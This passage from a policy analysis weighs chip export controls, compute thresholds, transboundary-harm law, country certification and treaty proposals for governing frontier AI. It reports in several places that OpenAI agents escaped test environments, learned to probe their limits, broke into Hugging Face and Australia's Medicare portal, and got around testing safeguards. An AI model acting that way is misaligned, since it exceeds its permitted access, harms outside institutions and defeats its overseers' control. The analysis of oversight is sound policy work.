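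The American controls have a different purpose from laws on catastrophic risk. BIS described the 2022 and 2023 rules as a way to restrict China's ability to buy and make chips "critical for military advantage". The H200 conditions deal with supply, volume, buyers and the chips themselves. None of them requires a buyer to isolate its test computers or assess its models. Country C could write such requirements into its licences, and they would apply from the first day of training. It would have to send inspectors to check that buyers complied.

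### Cheaper training and smaller runs

A fixed threshold covers less as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, as Stix and colleagues assume, a level of performance that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 3.3 × 10^25 next year, 1.1 × 10^25 the year after, and less than the EU's threshold in three years. Sara Hooker, a researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

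Defenders can answer that the leading developers also use more computing power each year, so the threshold still picks out the most capable models. This answer is good if the aim is to monitor those models, but weak if a particular ability is dangerous no matter who develops it, because smaller developers will reach that ability later with training runs they do not have to report. Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but it would then cover many more developers.

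Developers can also change a model substantially without another large training run. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing power of pre-training. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that is at most 10^24 FLOP, which the 10,000-chip cluster could complete in 28 hours. They can also give a finished model more computing power while it works on a problem, or train a small model on the answers of a large one.

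Reinforcement learning, the stage in which some of OpenAI's agents picked up the habit of probing their limits, can take far more computing power than ordinary fine-tuning. But a developer can spread much of this computing across many machines and weeks, because it consists of the model attempting practice tasks. Although the state laws count this later training, an official who looks for one big run could still miss the stage that made the model dangerous.

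Internal use may involve no training. OpenAI's test in July ran about 1,200 agents on finished models, which a threshold for training runs would not cover. The American limit on rented chips does cover such use, because it counts capacity rented for any purpose except product-recommendation systems. It adds up data centres that share work but seems to count unconnected ones separately, so a Chinese company that rented 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites might need no licence. The company could hardly train one large model that way, but it could run many agents.

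### Smuggled chips, Chinese chips and downloaded models

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A developer with a tenth of them could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 26 days at the assumed rate. In October 2026 police arrested the owner of a Californian server business on charges of using false paperwork to send more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes a technical way to track chips, notes that investigators in such cases had to piece together the route from shipping and payment records months or years later.

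Newer evidence comes from the models themselves. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers. The software divides this job among the processing units on each chip, so the pattern of numbers depends on how many units the chip has. The H100 and H200 have 132, and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Some of the original numbers survive training almost unchanged. UnemploymentLabs, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, found patterns that match Blackwell in six models from four Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. According to a Vietnamese account, Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), a Blackwell chip reproduced 461 of the 469 rows of numbers the group tested from one DeepSeek model, but an H100 could not reproduce them.

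The group acknowledges that its findings "do not establish where the chips were located" (The Vanguard, *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, 2026). The companies may have rented the chips abroad, and may have trained the models on other hardware after the first step. No outside group has yet repeated all the tests on real chips. The method also needs published weights, so it cannot test models that developers keep in-house.

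To find diverted chips sooner, Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of exported chips, such as audits, statements from the owner or signals from the chip. In March the industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, claims Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Verifying a chip's location would help to catch smugglers but would not reveal what the chip was computing.

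Chinese chips could weaken the controls more permanently. Huawei's Ascend chips were still slower than Nvidia's in late 2025 but increasingly capable of training models, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on chips of its own design. If that is true and others can do the same at larger scale, the United States will lose its leverage over Chinese AI development, however well it enforces its rules.

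DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models' weights, and running a copy takes a small fraction of the chips that trained the model. Export controls can delay the next such model, but no control on chips can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### What a report of a training run reveals

If the 2023 reporting duty had still been in force in May 2026, OpenAI would probably have had to report training the internal model that later broke into Hugging Face, provided that the training used more than 10^26 FLOP. Officials would then have known about the model even though OpenAI never meant to sell it. They can get a similar clue from records of chip purchases and electricity use, because a developer with a huge cluster and no new product is probably using the cluster for something else.

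The report would not have shown officials whether the work was safe. The number of operations does not depend on whether a test environment is sealed or has a route to the internet, or on whether the training rewards caution or persistence regardless of the consequences. The 2023 order also required developers to share the results of safety tests, but in the Hugging Face case the danger came from a test that was still running. Inspectors can use a computation threshold to choose which laboratories to visit, but they still have to examine the work there.

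### Cost, competition and concentration of power

Jefferies, an investment bank, forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, according to The Vanguard's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that the rule would not affect total revenue because so many other customers are waiting for chips. That is plausible while chips are scarce, but would be less so if demand fell. Data centres in South-East Asia that depend on Chinese customers have no such queue of other buyers. A reporting duty costs far less, since the developer already knows how much computation it plans to use.

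Nvidia and others argue that keeping American chips out of China helps Chinese chipmakers grow. The US government accepted part of this argument when it allowed sales of the H200. But Beijing also restricted the H200, so American sales would not have kept China dependent for long. Democratic senators objected to the sales because the chips could help China's military and make its cyberattacks more effective. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The controls can slow Chinese developers now and still speed up the search for substitutes. Slowing a rival may not make a catastrophe less likely, since developers that rely on smuggled chips have good reason to hide their work from inspectors.

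Critics also worry about power, because a government that decides who gets chips influences who can build advanced AI and can use that position for other ends. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for licences, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*. American companies are largely exempt from the new licences for the five countries, which gives them an advantage over local competitors. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump has suggested Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, so the controls may also become something to trade in negotiations.

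These are strong objections to using chip exports as the main tool against catastrophic risk. Published criteria and oversight by legislators would reduce the danger of favouritism. In November a House of Representatives committee published the licence figures for China, which the public would not otherwise have seen. The objections have much less force against a duty to report large training runs, because officials who only receive reports cannot ration chips or choose who may train a model. The United States had such a duty for less than fifteen months.

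## Agreements between states on AI development

A government that controls chip exports can slow a laboratory abroad, but it needs the consent of that laboratory's home country to send inspectors inside. States can give that consent in an agreement, and they can also commit to regulating their own developers.

### What a country already owes its neighbours

International law already puts a duty on the country where a hazard arises. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. Canada and the United States took the dispute to a tribunal, which ruled in 1941 that no state may let its territory be a source of fumes that seriously injure another state, when there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. The tribunal awarded compensation and set limits on how the smelter could operate.

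The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, wrote general rules on preventing cross-border harm in its *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001). Under these rules, the country where a hazardous activity takes place must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm in other countries, or at least to reduce the risk. The activity needs the country's prior authorisation, based on a risk assessment. The country must also notify the countries likely to be affected and give them up to six months to reply before it decides. The articles cover a small chance of disaster as well as a high chance of lesser harm. The standard is due diligence, meaning the effort a responsible government would make, so a country that meets it is not in breach merely because an accident happens.

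In principle, this duty applies earlier than any import rule. If Models 1 and 2 in the four-model example could seriously harm people in country B, country A should assess them and warn B, whether or not anyone sells them. However, Australia had no warning before an OpenAI agent entered its Medicare portal.

One reason is that the articles are hard to enforce. States had based no treaty on them by July 2015, according to the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*. The basic duty to prevent harm binds states as customary law, but they disagree about the detailed procedures. A country also cannot sue another at the International Court of Justice without the other's consent, and neither the United States nor China accepts the court's general jurisdiction.

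Country A also cannot warn B about a test it does not know about, and no American federal law required OpenAI to report its tests. B could argue that this ignorance is a breach. Since July 2026 every government has known that agents can escape from tests, so a responsible one would make its developers seal their test computers. This is B's best legal argument, but A could point to laws such as California's SB 53 as evidence of reasonable effort. B would struggle to prove otherwise before harm occurred.

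After harm occurs, B has to prove where it came from. At Trail, both governments knew which smelter the fumes came from. Hugging Face detected the intruders in its systems but could not tell whose agents they were, and Services Australia learned the source because OpenAI wrote to it. A developer that kept quiet might never be identified. The articles also cover only significant harm that arises through an activity's "physical consequences". Reading statistics on a government server probably doesn't qualify, but shutting down a hospital's equipment probably would.

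In 2006 the International Law Commission added principles on allocating the losses when a hazardous activity causes harm despite due care, according to a United Nations introductory note. Compensation is a better remedy for limited harm, such as damaged crops, than for a catastrophe.

### Certifying countries instead of products

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes enforcing a similar duty through trade. States would create an International AI Organization to certify countries. To qualify, a country would have to write international safety standards into its law and show that it can enforce them. Members would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell chips to those countries.

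In aviation, an airline's access to a foreign market can already depend on its own government's oversight. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries supervise their airlines, and the United States can bar a country's airlines from operating there if that country's supervision falls short. The test applies to the regulator, so even a careful airline can lose its American routes if its government supervises airlines poorly.

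Trager and colleagues sketch one set of standards under which a country would require licences for models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, for companies that use large amounts of computing power, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A developer would have to describe its data, training method and hardware to its own regulator before creating the model. Data centres could not serve unlicensed companies or projects. Country A's regulator would therefore know about Model 1 before training began, and about Model 2 even if the firm never sold it.

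Certification can also reach a developer with no foreign customers, because its government wants to protect the country's exporters. Suppose country A has three AI companies with yearly foreign sales of €10 billion, €5 billion and zero. The third company can ignore country B's import rule. But if A loses its certificate, its companies lose €15 billion in yearly sales, so A's government has a reason to supervise all three, and the two exporters have a reason to demand that it does.

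If oversight costs each of the three companies €1.3 billion a year, including the value of the internal use it must give up, the total is €3.9 billion. A's government gains by supervising all three if there is more than a 26% chance (3.9 ÷ 15) that members would otherwise close their markets. For the largest exporter alone, the threshold is 13%. The threat has to be more believable when all three are supervised, because the exporters' sales must also cover the cost of supervising a company that exports nothing.

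To make the threat of trade bans believable, Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only countries that have written the bans into their own law. International punishment usually fails because each government hopes that another will bear the cost. The bans would then apply by default, and a government that wanted to spare a trading partner would have to violate the agreement and risk losing its own certificate.

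Trade law would probably allow a carefully designed scheme. Trager and colleagues rely on the exceptions in world trade agreements for safety and national security, and note that those agreements favour international standards over national ones. But an AI scheme that punished a careful company for its government's failings could meet an objection raised in an earlier dispute over shrimp. The United States had refused shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body faulted the scheme, partly because it excluded shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets in uncertified countries. It accepted a more flexible version in 2001.

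The scheme has practical weaknesses too. A border official can't tell by inspecting a car whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design it. Sellers of certified wood keep records of each step from forest to shop, but companies can use software over the internet or copy it without leaving such records. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. The ban would work best on AI services that companies sell openly and worst on goods whose makers used AI at some stage.

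The threat is also weakest against the United States, the country that matters most. The EU spent months in 2026 trying to get access to Anthropic's Mythos, so it would be reluctant to shut out all American AI if Washington failed an audit. It also could not refuse chips to the country whose companies design them. If a large market left the scheme, others might follow, which Trager and colleagues describe as a possible cascade. The scheme could discipline small and middle-sized countries while the United States and China stayed outside it.

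A certified country may still supervise badly. Trager and colleagues point to the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' laws against money laundering. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. They add that trends in money laundering are hard to measure, so nobody can be sure how much crime this prevented. An AI organisation could likewise certify that a country has good laws without knowing what happened inside its laboratories.

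The scheme leaves inspection to national regulators partly because countries with leading developers do not want foreign inspectors to learn their companies' methods. But the international organisation needs some of the same knowledge to write good standards. For example, it cannot sensibly set a computation threshold without knowing how much more efficient training has become. Governments could brief a few trusted officials, as some do when they share intelligence with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, but they would probably still withhold their most valuable secrets.

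### A treaty that limits training

Other proposals would forbid some training altogether. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, finds that they generally set lower computation thresholds than existing laws.

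One of the most detailed draft agreements comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation. MIRI believes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping progress toward superintelligence for as long as necessary, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council and bring in as many other countries as possible.

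The draft divides training runs by size:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

The treaty's upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. By 2025, developers had passed it with models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). A new frontier model would be far above the limit, so the treaty would prohibit Model 1 before training started, whatever the firm planned to do with it.

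To enforce the limits, governments would first find the chips that already exist, using sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They would track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site. At monitored sites, inspectors would have continuous physical access and would check whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one.

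The limit of 16 chips makes sense given the training limits. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them perform 1.6 × 10^16. At that rate, someone with a legal unmonitored cluster would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so they could carry out a small run without permission. Reaching the prohibited zone at 10^24 FLOP would take about two years of continuous work.

That margin would disappear if training kept becoming more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, work that takes 16 chips now would take about five next year and less than one after three years. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues reject this as undesirable even if it were possible, so they also propose banning some AI research. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, encouraging whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Scher and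 colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

If a country broke the rules, the others would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. They could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its work, wording that leaves room for sabotage or even a military attack. Such threats might deter a small country but would be extremely dangerous against a nuclear power. If the United States or China cheated, the other could do little except protest, impose sanctions or leave the treaty.

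A country could also leave the treaty openly and start training at once, since the treaty lets everyone keep their chips. With 100,000 chips at monitored sites, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days at the same rate. Scher and colleagues accept that this short warning is a weakness. They decided against requiring countries to destroy the chips because they could still be used to run today's models.

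This choice also exposes the draft's largest gap, which is that it restricts training but leaves the use of existing models mostly alone. That was easier to defend in 2025. Scher and colleagues wrote that governments would have to control use too, with more intrusive inspections, if developers had already trained a model whose mere use could cause a catastrophe or one that could automate much of AI research. The 2026 break-ins and GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities have since made the gap more serious, because a treaty that only stopped new training would leave Model 2 running.

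### What inspectors could check today

Scher and colleagues say that inspectors need physical access because remote checks are still at an early stage. How much inspectors can learn depends on what they are trying to find out.

| Question | How inspectors could find out | How reliable it would be now |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the largest clusters? | Chip sales, electricity use, intelligence | Good for very large sites, poor for small ones |
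| Are the chips training a new model or running an old one? | Continuous access to the chips | Possible in principle, with no large-scale test |
| Is a test environment cut off from the internet? | A visit and the network records | Good at sites they can visit |
| What does the developer use its model for in-house? | Activity logs, staff interviews | Weak without the company's cooperation |
| Are researchers working on forbidden methods? | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Weak |

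Physical things are the easiest to check. Internal use and research, the parts of automated AI development that worry people most, leave much less evidence. A cluster that runs a model to answer customers' questions may look almost the same from outside as one that runs the same model to design its successor. Inspectors could compare the company's logs with the chips' activity, but they would still need a workable definition of forbidden research.

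An agreement on AI development would be harder to verify than comparisons with nuclear inspection tend to suggest. The IAEA measures physical materials, uranium and plutonium, whereas a better training method can be sent in an email. Trager and colleagues point out that under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the IAEA checks only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons. An AI inspectorate would instead have to enter the laboratories of the most advanced countries. The IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

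The IAEA began to use intelligence from its member states after the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq's clandestine nuclear sites were discovered. An AI treaty would need such intelligence from the start to detect undeclared sites.

A modest agreement could begin with measures that inspectors can check. Governments could require developers to isolate their test computers, keep records of their agents' network activity, and let foreign experts examine the computers and the records.

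### Diplomacy in the autumn of 2026

Part of the case for slowing AI development came from Anthropic, which would itself have to slow down. In an essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", the company's Dario Amodei proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that, the news agency ANI reported. The other two proposals depend on other companies and governments.

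Nine days later, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the Finnish president's website. It cites AI systems that got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and the European Commission. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them.

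The appeal asks companies for independent evaluations and mandatory tests before deployment, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, help with verification and convene governments when AI reaches certain capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

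The demand for tests applies from the same point as most import rules, so it also misses models that stay in-house. The proposed institution could act earlier, because a model can pass a capability threshold during training, but the appeal leaves governments to negotiate those thresholds. The appeal is not binding and does not ask for research to slow down, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian summary of Politico's reporting. Stubb told Politico that he would prefer a body within the UN but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the proposal over the UN's role.

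The United States and China agreed to hold separate talks after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington in September. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for pre-release testing of advanced models before the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, and that they had agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents.

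The alert channel is the more useful part for risks during development. If an agent from an American test entered a Chinese government network, Beijing might take it for an attack by the American state, and a quick message could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But Washington can pass on only what it knows, and OpenAI itself took about eight weeks to record the Medicare breach. The channel would work much better if both governments required their developers to monitor their agents and report escapes quickly.

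Trump has refused to go further. At the September summit he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. He has dismissed the idea that AI threatens human existence as a "hoax", according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). His position makes any limit on training unlikely for now, since a treaty without the United States would leave out OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States instead paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

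Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that in a debate on 22 October, several members of the European Parliament compared the risks of AI to those of nuclear weapons, and Michael McNamara of Ireland said that Europe must talk to people it disagrees with, including China. The Parliament was more divided over how strictly to regulate AI at home.

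On 9 November, governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, as Teige (2026) reports in *Finland's AI Safety Push*. EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI later that week and agreed to return to it in February 2027, according to Report.az's *Costa* (2026).

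Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, partly because of concern about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys. The Financial Times' *EU renews push for global AI rules after midterms weaken Trump* (2026) reported that Brussels thought an international deal more attainable after the elections. According to Uuk's summary of the article, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw working with Congress as a chance to discuss global rules but warned that it would take time.

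The EU may be expecting too much of the election, because the president still negotiates American treaties and two thirds of the Senate must approve them. Congress could help more by passing a domestic law that requires incident reports and lets officials suspend dangerous training, though it would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. American negotiators could then offer to keep these rules in place as part of an agreement, and other countries could check whether the United States was enforcing them.

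At a meeting in Brussels on 1 December, EU ministers again called for a global agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which relays Politico. Hungary had proposed placing outside evaluators in the laboratories that develop advanced models. If the laboratories' home countries agreed, this would reach further into development than the pre-deployment tests in the appeal. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board, which several civil-society groups have asked EU leaders to support, Uuk reports.

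### The sceptics' case

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights organisation in Berlin, thinks the search for a treaty is a distraction. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that negotiations would take years while companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions.

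Governments need not wait for a treaty to enforce existing law, but that law has gaps that stricter enforcement can't close. The EU's powers over unreleased models are uncertain, and hacking laws usually require intent. Treaties can also come quickly when governments share a goal. According to Trager and colleagues, 52 governments took about a month in 1944 to negotiate the convention that created the International Civil Aviation Organization. The United States and China do not yet share a goal on AI.

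Another objection is that the burdens would fall unequally. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China run the executive council, and other countries accept limits that those two interpret. Trager and colleagues would consider reserving board seats for countries with the most advanced AI industries, because those countries might not join otherwise. Poorer countries could reasonably ask why they should give up computing power to contain a danger that comes mostly from American and Chinese companies. Offers of technical help and shared access to AI would answer part of this complaint, but would leave poorer countries dependent on the goodwill of the leading ones.

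A freeze could also protect today's leading companies from competition. If the world banned training above 10^24 FLOP while existing models stayed in use, OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, but a new European developer could not lawfully train a rival. The leaders could not build better models either, and anyone could still use the open models above the limit, but the leaders would face less competition than they do now. A treaty could reduce this advantage by making them share access on fair terms, which they would probably resist.

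The hardest objection concerns secret programmes, particularly military ones. Trager and colleagues limit their scheme to civilian AI because they expect arms control to take longer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that AI laws often exempt defence and national security, which governments frequently regulate through unpublished rules. Outsiders cannot tell whether such rules exist. A government could sign a treaty, open its companies to inspectors and continue the same work at a military base.

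How easily it could hide that work depends on where the treaty sets the limit. At the rate assumed earlier, 1,000 H100 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. Their servers would draw roughly 1.3 megawatts, an ordinary load for an industrial site. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take 100,000 chips and about 130 megawatts, which is far harder to conceal. A low limit stops dangerous training earlier, before developers can build more capable models, but verifying it would require intelligence agencies to find much smaller sites. Scher and colleagues chose the low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They concede that leaders might have to choose between the risk that another country is secretly building superintelligence and the risk of abandoning the treaty to build it themselves.
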